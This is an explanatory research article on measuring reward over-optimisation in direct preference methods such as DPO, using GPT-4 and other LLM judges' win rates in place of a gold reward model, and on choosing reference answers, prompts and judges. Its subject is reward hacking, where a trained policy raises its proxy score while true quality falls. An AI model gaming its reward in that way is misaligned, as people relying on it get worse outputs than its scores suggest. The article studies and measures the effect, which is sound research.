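# Using LLM judge win rates in place of gold reward in over-optimisation studies

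## Gold reward, over-optimisation and training without a reward model

Over-optimisation in language model training occurs when the real quality of a model's responses falls while its score on the measure used in training keeps rising. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Detecting it requires two scores for the same model. The proxy reward is the imperfect measure that training optimises, and the gold reward is whatever the study treats as true quality. If the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, further training is doing harm.

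Some widely used training methods, most notably Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), produce no separate proxy reward, and their users rarely have a gold reward. Researchers have used a win rate instead. A strong language model compares the trained model's response to each prompt with a fixed reference answer and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the trained model's response. How strongly a falling win rate indicates over-optimisation depends on how well it substitutes for the gold reward used in earlier experiments, which measured over-optimisation in models trained against an explicit reward.

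### From preferences to rewards

Training of this kind starts from comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked hired labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons, which later work on DPO has reused. The labels are noisy. On a subset of the comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

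The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a predicted win probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two units gives 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change it. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot show whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another.

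A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the one that lost. The model that will actually talk to users then learns to produce responses with high reward. The literature calls it the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses. The usual objective is to maximise

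E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which preference training starts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: sample responses from the policy, take log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) for each, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the reference policy has a divergence of zero. One that gave only responses from a tenth of the reference policy's probability mass, keeping their relative odds, would be log 10 or about 2.3 nats away.

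The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more here, because a reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data.

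### The experiment with a gold reward model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed over-optimisation without a gold reward. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model gave lower scores. They noted that this check is not conclusive, because the two models may share flaws, and that the rigorous alternative, having people compare snapshots of the policy, is slow and expensive.

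Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model improves on the proxy even on fresh prompts, and the fault lies in the measure. Holding back prompts for testing therefore doesn't protect against over-optimisation, but using a second measure does.

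In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, holding out a tenth of the pairs for validation. After optimising a policy against a proxy, they could score the results with both models as often as they liked. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

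They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. Its divergence from the initial policy can be calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning changes the weights step by step, and its divergence has to be measured.

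Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the horizontal axis of their plots. Bai and colleagues had already found that reward was roughly linear in d. Their explanation was that, for a small change in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change while reward grows in proportion to it, because the initial policy has not yet been tuned for reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proved an upper bound on the gain in reward that is also linear in d. If the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a policy within K nats of the initial policy can gain at most s√(2K). The proof bounds the gain by K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t, then chooses the t that makes this bound smallest. They also proved a ceiling that depends on the number of comparisons in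 the training data and does not rise with further divergence. This ceiling can explain a plateau in gold reward, but not a decline.

The decline is what Gao and colleagues measured. Gold reward R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. The constant α sets how fast gold reward rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the returns diminish and then reverse. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or 4 nats, and all the gain would be gone by 16 nats.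 The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at e times that distance, so it falls much more gently after its peak. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the origin. Gao and colleagues tried forms without this defect, but they fitted and extrapolated less well.

Each of these formulas has two free constants, and a hump-shaped curve is easy to fit, so it is reasonable to question how far to trust them. The best-of-n formula is better supported, because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, where it held.

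Gao and colleagues tied the constants to two ways in which a proxy can fail. In the first, the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking responses with a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, and the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the variance of gold reward divided by the total variance. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. This noise lowers α relative to the slope of the proxy curve, but it can't make gold reward fall. Gold reward falls only if the policy reaches responses unlike those the proxy learned from, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a proxy that learned "longer is better" from moderately long answers will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to this second failure. In their runs, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew larger,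 while for reinforcement learning a single α worked for every proxy size.

The researchers also found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation under different methods. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. Its effect was like that of early stopping, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

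The curves are also averages, and results for single prompts can differ greatly from them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n sampling with n = 10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it returned a definition of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

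The gold model is correct by definition, and the experiment measures only how far a proxy drifts from it. It does not measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation. But the labels and the final scores come from the same function, so if gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the proxy has failed to capture that function, and no other explanation is needed. The design remains in use. Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes.

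### How DPO does away with the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective given earlier and asked which policy maximises it. For a given reward r, define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra shows that, for each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π_r itself. The result is an old one; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points to its roots in statistical physics and control theory.

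As a recipe it is of little use, because computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

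p(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

DPO adjusts the policy directly to minimise the average of −log p over the preference data. It does not train a reward model, and the policy does not need to generate text during training. IPO and SLiC apply other loss functions to the same difference. Methods of this kind are called direct alignment algorithms.

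### Why the implicit reward cannot serve as gold

A DPO run yields the quantity β log(π/π_ref), known as the implicit reward, with no extra work. Plotting its average against d can't reveal over-optimisation, because the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses is, by definition, the KL divergence. The average implicit reward is therefore β times KL, or βd². For any fixed β, the curve is a parabola that keeps rising whether the responses are getting better or turning into gibberish.

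A simpler objection than the algebraic one is that training fits the implicit reward itself. The implicit reward therefore plays the same role as the proxy in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, and a proxy cannot be used to detect its own errors. If the policy has come to overvalue long answers, its implicit reward overvalues them to the same degree, because the two are one function written in two ways.

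An implicit reward from another DPO-trained model would avoid this circularity, but evidence on how such rewards generalise suggests it would still be a doubtful gold measure. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same preference data and tested how often each ranked the better response higher. On fresh data from the same source, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at worst. The average gap is small, but it matters because over-optimisation studies focus on responses that have moved away from the training data.

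Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on particular words. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not change the reward of a paraphrase, or may even lower it. In their tests, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones on paraphrases or translations of familiar responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

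### The missing score and the proposed substitute

A DPO run on human preference data thus produces a policy, a loss, an implicit reward and a distance from the reference policy, none of which is an independent assessment of the responses. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier had supplied the preference labels, so it could also serve as gold reward, and they plotted its score against KL divergence as Gao and colleagues would have done. They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they asked GPT-4 to compare the policy's output with a reference answer from the dataset and reported the win rate.

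Stiennon and colleagues had already judged their policies by how often people preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset; a model trained on human feedback scored 61%, and a supervised model ten times its size scored 43%. Rafailov and colleagues also measured win rates, but with GPT-4 as the judge. Late in training, the GPT-4 win rate in the dialogue task fell slightly, and they left open whether this was over-optimisation. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) took up the question, explicitly using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward.

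A gold reward model produces the preference labels and also scores the trained policy. When an LLM judge's win rate replaces the gold reward, people supply the labels and the judge scores the policy, and their criteria may differ. A policy could therefore keep learning what the labellers liked while its win rate falls.

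## The study that put GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether training without a reward model leads to over-optimisation. There was some reason to suspect that it does, since Park and others had found that the responses of DPO-trained models kept getting longer during training, even after their win rate had stopped improving. But the usual explanation, that the policy eventually writes text its reward model misjudges, did not obviously apply, because DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

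### The procedure

The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger version of the preference data from Stiennon and colleagues, with 92,000 pairs. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They first trained each model to summarise from examples and used the result as its reference policy. They then trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of the penalty coefficient β per method, for a total of 63 training runs of one epoch (a single pass through the data) each.

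The three methods differ only in their loss. Write m for the margin, which is β times the difference between log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response and for the rejected one. The losses are then

- DPO: −log σ(m)
- IPO: (m − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

When a pair's margin has reached 3, the DPO loss is 0.05 and would shrink further if the margin grew, so training still increases the margin, but weakly. The SLiC loss is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. The IPO loss is 4, and training reduces the margin towards 1.

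β determines how far the policy has to move to reach a given margin. A margin of 1 requires a difference of 10 nats between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, and 100 nats at β = 0.01, so a low β tends to produce a large divergence. These methods don't cap the divergence, so the researchers had to measure it, even though they call each β a KL budget.

At four evenly spaced checkpoints during each run, and again at the end, the policy summarised 256 held-out posts. A dated version of GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09) compared each summary with the human summary in the dataset, in random order to offset position bias. The researchers sampled the policy's summaries at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the judge saw summaries from the same distribution that the KL divergence describes. A lower temperature would have narrowed that distribution.

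### A rise and then a fall

With all three methods, the win rate first rose with divergence and then fell. The plots of finished runs combine models trained with different values of β into one curve, so a fall there means that models trained with a weaker penalty finished with lower win rates. This differs somewhat from over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues measured it, because each run has its own implicit reward, which averages βd², and a run can finish with a larger divergence but a lower implicit reward than another. For example, a run with β = 0.5 that ends at a divergence of 4 nats has an average implicit reward of 2, while one with β = 0.05 that ends at 30 nats has 1.5.

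The curves within a single run are better evidence. There β is fixed, so the implicit reward rises whenever the divergence does. Rafailov and colleagues found that divergence rose almost without interruption during training, while the win rates of many weakly penalised runs peaked at about 25% of the epoch and then declined. (An appendix links the early decline to a low KL budget and the main text to a wide one; the main text's version agrees better with the other results.)

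A quarter of an epoch is only about 180 updates at 128 pairs per update, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The checkpoints are also far apart, so the true peaks could be somewhat earlier or later.

Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference policy at the same β, and its win rates were low and began to decline almost immediately. The two larger models did much better, and the largest was the least prone to decline. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for small and large policies. But they varied policy size and proxy size separately, and larger proxies held up better. Under DPO one network is both policy and proxy, so a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy. That would reconcile the two results, though neither study tested it.

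IPO ended at lower divergences than DPO or SLiC for the same β, and its win rate fell less. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, its win rate fell little or not at all. This is consistent with IPO's loss being the only one of the three that penalises a margin for growing too large.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a different measure of distance, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. They estimated it from the preferred summaries in held-out data, treating these as the reference policy's own responses. The estimate is the average drop in the log-probability of a preferred summary. Other researchers had noticed this drop under DPO and wondered whether it was a fault, since training is supposed to favour those responses. The win rate again rose and then fell as the drop grew, so some loss of probability on the preferred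 responses accompanies improvement.

A smaller experiment used Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO and SLiC produced the same general pattern, so it is not limited to Pythia or to summarisation.

### Length accounts for only part of it

The decline could have come from the policy learning to favour longer responses too strongly, in which case correcting for length should remove it. To test this, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an extra loss term that offsets the difference in length between the two responses. The correction changed the relationship between win rate and divergence, but the decline remained and may even have got worse. Over part of the range, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

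They also tested how well a summary's length alone predicts its log(π/π_ref). Length was a much better predictor for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and a better predictor at small divergences than at large ones. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to its reference policy, relies more heavily on simple features such as length. These results don't rule out the possibility that the judge also favours longer answers.

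### How well the formula fits

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(α − β log d), with the win rate as R and α and β again as fitted constants. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, and they called the accuracy of the fit somewhat surprising. They also reported that a quadratic in d did about as well.

Both successful formulas use d, and the unsuccessful one uses d². Taken together, the two comparisons therefore favour the square root of the divergence as the horizontal axis, but not the logarithm in the formula. Without a constant term, a quadratic in d is the formula that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, so these win rates did not distinguish between the two laws. The fits to win rates were also not tested on new data, whereas the best-of-n formula was.

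The formula gives zero at d = 0. This suited the gold scores of Gao and colleagues, who had shifted them to start at zero. A win rate needs a similar adjustment, because the policy at d = 0 is the reference policy, which wins some of its comparisons with human summaries. Rafailov and colleagues don't mention subtracting the starting win rate or adding a constant to the formula.

The starting value affects the decline that the formula predicts. Whatever α and β are, at twice the peak's distance the curve retains 61% of its peak height above the starting value. Suppose the reference policy wins 30% of its comparisons and the best checkpoint, at d = 3, wins 50%. A curve that starts at zero predicts a win rate of 31% at d = 6, and a curve that starts at 30% predicts 42%. Anyone who refits the formula to win rates should include the starting value and should not compare the resulting constants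 with those of Gao and colleagues.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs cannot replace the win rate

Measuring a win rate takes more computation than checking how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher in held-out pairs, because the policy has to generate responses and a judge has to evaluate them. Rafailov and colleagues plotted this ranking accuracy against the win rate. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. For IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from differences between model sizes. The training loss predicted the win rate no better.

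*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied a related measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The accuracy of the implicit reward depends instead on how these probabilities have changed from the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and training cuts this to 10 times, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly even though the policy still favours the rejected response.

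Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly are hard to correct. Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by c nats, the order flips only when the DPO loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 50, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.007. In a run with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the published preference-trained models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%.

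The study then compared ranking accuracy with win rate during DPO training of the same model on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged 500 responses. The two measures rose together while the weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still declining when this happened, so it was not ordinary overfitting. Someone who watched only the loss would have had no reason to stop training.

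The two studies use different measures but are compatible. Rafailov and colleagues pool many checkpoints, which could easily make a relationship that is positive early in training and negative later look like no relationship. In either case, the decline appears only in the policy's responses, so a study of over-optimisation has to generate responses and have something judge them.

### An explanation without a reward model

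Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of constraints. The loss depends only on the difference within each pair of responses in the dataset, so it places no direct limit on the probability of any other response.

Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain two contradictory comparisons: A beat B in one, and B beat A in the other. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the total DPO loss is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), where m is β times log(π(A)/π(B)). This is smallest when m = 0, so any policy that makes A and B equally likely is optimal. That includes a policy that answers A and B 50% of the time each, but also one that answers them 1% of the time each and C the other 98%, even though C appears in neither comparison. The paper considers the limiting case, in which all the probability is on C.

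The example also shows why β offers less protection in DPO than in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples, so it penalises a policy that moves towards C. In the DPO loss, β only multiplies the margin between A and B. The derivation of DPO assumes a penalty over all responses, but with finite data the loss enforces it only on the pairs in the dataset. A real dataset has tens of thousands of pairs, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

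To test whether training produces such policies, the researchers built a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chooses a path through a tree. They trained it on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths that were not in the data, while the paths in the preference pair lost probability. Repeated DPO runs spread the probability differently, as expected if the loss does not determine where it should go.

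A second explanation, in an appendix, treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate decision. On this view, the policy's scores for possible next tokens act as forecasts of the final reward. Each forecast depends on β log Σ exp(Q/β), summed over every possible next token, where Q is the forecast for that token. As β shrinks, this expression approaches the largest Q. A single overestimated token, perhaps one that never occurs in the data at that point, can then inflate the forecasts for everything before it. This would help explain why weakly penalised runs deteriorate most.

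Both accounts are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The argument about constraints proves that the loss permits bad policies, but the loss also permits good ones, and how the network generalises determines which of them training reaches. The toy experiment shows probability moving to unseen responses with one preference pair, but the researchers did not check where the probability went in the summarisation runs or whether that shift lowered the GPT-4 win rates.

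### What the design leaves open

People labelled the training pairs, but only GPT-4 judged the checkpoints' summaries, so a falling win rate has several possible causes. The summaries may have become worse by almost anyone's standards. The policy may have kept moving towards a preference of the labellers that GPT-4 does not share. Or GPT-4 may have made more mistakes as the summaries became more unusual.

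The lack of correlation between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate could arise because the policy wrote bad summaries unlike any in the held-out pairs, or because GPT-4 and the labellers valued different things. A large fall in win rate far from the reference policy is hard to explain by a difference in criteria. The exact position of the peak is much less certain, because small differences between GPT-4's criteria and the labellers' could move it.

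The statistical evidence is also limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration once and reported no error bars, citing the cost of computing. With 256 prompts, a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The main evidence for a real decline is that many configurations show it. All the Pythia runs used the same preference dataset, so they also do not show how the peak depends on dataset size. Aouad and colleagues note that the original scaling law did not address this either.

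Later summaries tend to omit these qualifications. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites the study as evidence that DPO and related methods degrade at higher KL budgets. It describes the implicit reward as departing from "human intent", although the experiment measured a departure from GPT-4's preferences.

### Later uses of the method

Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024), in *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, used GPT-4o win rates in place of reward and plotted them against the share of training data used. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. The win rates below are percentages averaged over three random seeds.

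| Dataset | Start | 10% of data | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 18.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 82.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 8.4 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 21.7 | 24.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 7.6 | 17.1 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 26.9 |

"Diminishing returns" would describe this result better than "over-optimisation", the term Khera and colleagues use, because the late declines are smaller than one percentage point and the win rate on OpenAssistant was still climbing at the end. KTO may resist over-optimisation better than DPO does, as they suggest, but their models, data and judge also differ from those of Rafailov and colleagues, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

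The study's formula is R(x) = r − (r − a)e^(−bx), where x is the percentage of data used, a the starting win rate and r the ceiling. It correctly gives a when x is 0. However, it can only rise towards r, so it could not have represented a decline had there been one. The listed ceilings equal the highest win rates observed, which leaves b as the only constant to fit. On OpenAssistant, the curve gives a win rate of 14.8% at a quarter of the data, but the measured rate was 10.4%.

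Other researchers have used these curves to argue for new training methods. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy from its loss. They plotted length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, against KL divergence at four checkpoints per method. Their method's win rate fell only modestly as divergence grew, and they concluded that it mitigates over-optimisation. Four checkpoints are weak evidence for this. In some of their settings a reward model had ranked the training responses, so they could also have scored the checkpoints with that model, which was the source of the labels, as Gao and colleagues did.

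Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, asked which method achieves the highest win rate at a given divergence. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data at four values of β and found that adjusting β for each preference pair gave a higher best win rate than ordinary DPO. Their judge was PairRM, a model trained to rank pairs of responses. It is closer to a reward model than to a prompted judge such as GPT-4, so "win rate" refers to rather different measurements in these papers.

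*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) stays closest to the original procedure, with 256 prompts, random ordering and gpt-4o-mini as the judge. It adds a second set of win rates from a "golden" reward model, trained on human comparisons from both the summarisation and the dialogue data. For each prompt, this model scores the policy's responses and the reference answers, and the higher score wins. Because it was trained on human choices, it can reveal a decline that appears only in the LLM judge's win rates. But unlike the gold model of Gao and colleagues, it did not produce the labels, and its scores may become unreliable on responses far from its training data.

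## Setting up the comparisons: reference answers, judge and prompt

A gold reward model scores one response at a time, but a win rate comes from comparisons, so the researcher has to choose what each response is compared against, which model judges the pair and what instructions the judge gets. These choices can change the same policy's win rate by several percentage points, sometimes enough to cross 50%. They are best made before looking at any curve and kept fixed for every checkpoint.

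### The reference answer

The easiest reference answer to obtain is the one that comes with the dataset, such as the human summaries of the Reddit posts. It doesn't depend on the training run, and anyone who repeats the study can use the same text. But answers in a dataset can be poor. For the dialogue experiments in the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues used the test responses that labellers had preferred. A language model had written each one, and the labeller had only found it better than one alternative, so it could still be wrong, as when the preferred response to "what is 7 plus 2" was "11".

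Another option is to sample one response per prompt from the reference policy and store it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly measured win rates against the starting model in a study of online DPO, which gathers new preference labels on the policy's own responses during training. Before training, both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution, so the expected win rate is 50%. The curve therefore has a known value at d = 0, which the win rates against human summaries lacked.

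But a policy may soon beat its starting model on almost every prompt, which leaves the win rate little room to rise. A policy can also beat its starting model while losing abilities that model had. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as the judge, policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points.

Public leaderboards usually compare every system with the answers of a single model, the anchor. They often choose a strong one because it gives decent answers on most topics and the policy is unlikely to surpass it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. It also had the judge compare every pair of models, and checked how well each anchor reproduced the resulting ranking.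 With the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, about 98% of model pairs came out in the same order. With o3, the strongest of the 22, the share was about 91%, the lowest for any anchor. Very weak anchors also did badly.

The reason is that o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose can't help rank them. The same problem arises with checkpoints, because only prompts on which two checkpoints get different verdicts help to show which is better. If each checkpoint beats the reference answer on 10% of prompts, independently of the other, their verdicts differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of prompts. If each wins half the time, their verdicts differ on 50%. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other more than this assumes, so the useful share will be smaller.

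This is a reason to choose a reference answer that the policy beats about half the time near the expected peak. Human-written Reddit summaries happened to meet that condition for the models in the DPO paper, whose best win rate was about 61%, but they would be a poor choice for a much stronger policy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise against using an anchor when comparing only two or three models. A researcher who suspects that the final checkpoint is worse than an earlier one can have the judge compare those two directly, to supplement the curve.

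### Evaluation prompts and sampling

The evaluation prompts should come from outside the training data and stay the same for every checkpoint. The smaller the decline the study has to detect, the more prompts it needs. Depending on its question, the study can use prompts similar to the training prompts, to measure over-optimisation under the conditions the policy was trained for, or prompts from another domain, which also test how well the training carries over.

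Changing the domain usually changes the reference answers too, which makes win rates hard to compare across domains. When Rafailov and colleagues had their Reddit-trained DPO policy summarise news articles, its win rate was 36%, compared with about 61% on Reddit posts. The policy may have summarised news less well, but the reference summaries were also different, because they came from a news dataset. It is safer to compare methods on the same news articles, where a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, had a win rate of 26%.

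The sampling temperature also affects win rates. At temperature 0, where the policy always takes the most likely next token, DPO's win rate on Reddit posts was about 61% and PPO's 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to the level of the untrained base model, while DPO's fell much less. A study at temperature 1 would therefore have found a much wider gap between the methods than one at temperature 0.

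For an over-optimisation curve, temperature 1 is the better default because the KL divergence is also computed at that temperature. One reason to sample at a lower temperature is that people often use models that way. If the win rate declines at temperature 1 but not at 0, the policy's less likely responses have got worse but its most likely wording has not. A second set of samples at temperature 0 from a few checkpoints is enough to check for this.

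Rafailov and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens in their over-optimisation study. With a cap like this, a policy that grows wordier during training will have more responses cut off mid-sentence, and the judge may mark them down for that. The researcher should record the share of responses that hit the cap at each checkpoint.

### The judge and its version

Recent studies use a wide range of judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used five open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. Oh and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-5 alongside several reward models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini on pairs that people had already judged, and found that its raw verdicts could rank models in the wrong order. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) included GPT-5.1 among seven judges in *Fairness or Fluency?*, a study of language bias.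 Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) used it as their main judge in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, to score answers drawn from retrieved documents.

A closed judge needs no local hardware and may be the most capable one available, but its owner can withdraw it. The dates below come from the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of model retirements.

| Judge | Used by | Shutdown date |
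|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | Rafailov and colleagues, DPO paper | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Rafailov and colleagues, over-optimisation study | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5, three sizes | Oh and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | Zhou and colleagues; Levy and colleagues | 1 April 2027 |

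Pinning a dated version, as both Rafailov studies did, prevents the judge from changing halfway through an experiment, but the provider can still withdraw that version. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but its list shows only three months for GPT-4.1 mini.

Once the judge model is no longer available, the existing curve remains valid as a record, but researchers can't add points to it, because a replacement judge would score new checkpoints on a different scale. Storing every response lets them redo the whole curve with a new judge. If the old judge is still running, having both judge the same stored pairs also shows how much of any change comes from the switch. With an open-weight judge, researchers can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings.

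Levy and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge shifted their absolute scores but left the ranking of their systems unchanged. A third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, correlated only moderately with GPT-5.1 on 220 individual answers (r = 0.44). Their judges scored single answers for faithfulness to the sources, so the ranking result may not transfer to win rates. If it does, changing the judge should affect the order of well-separated checkpoints less than the height of the curve, though neighbouring checkpoints near a flat peak could still change places.

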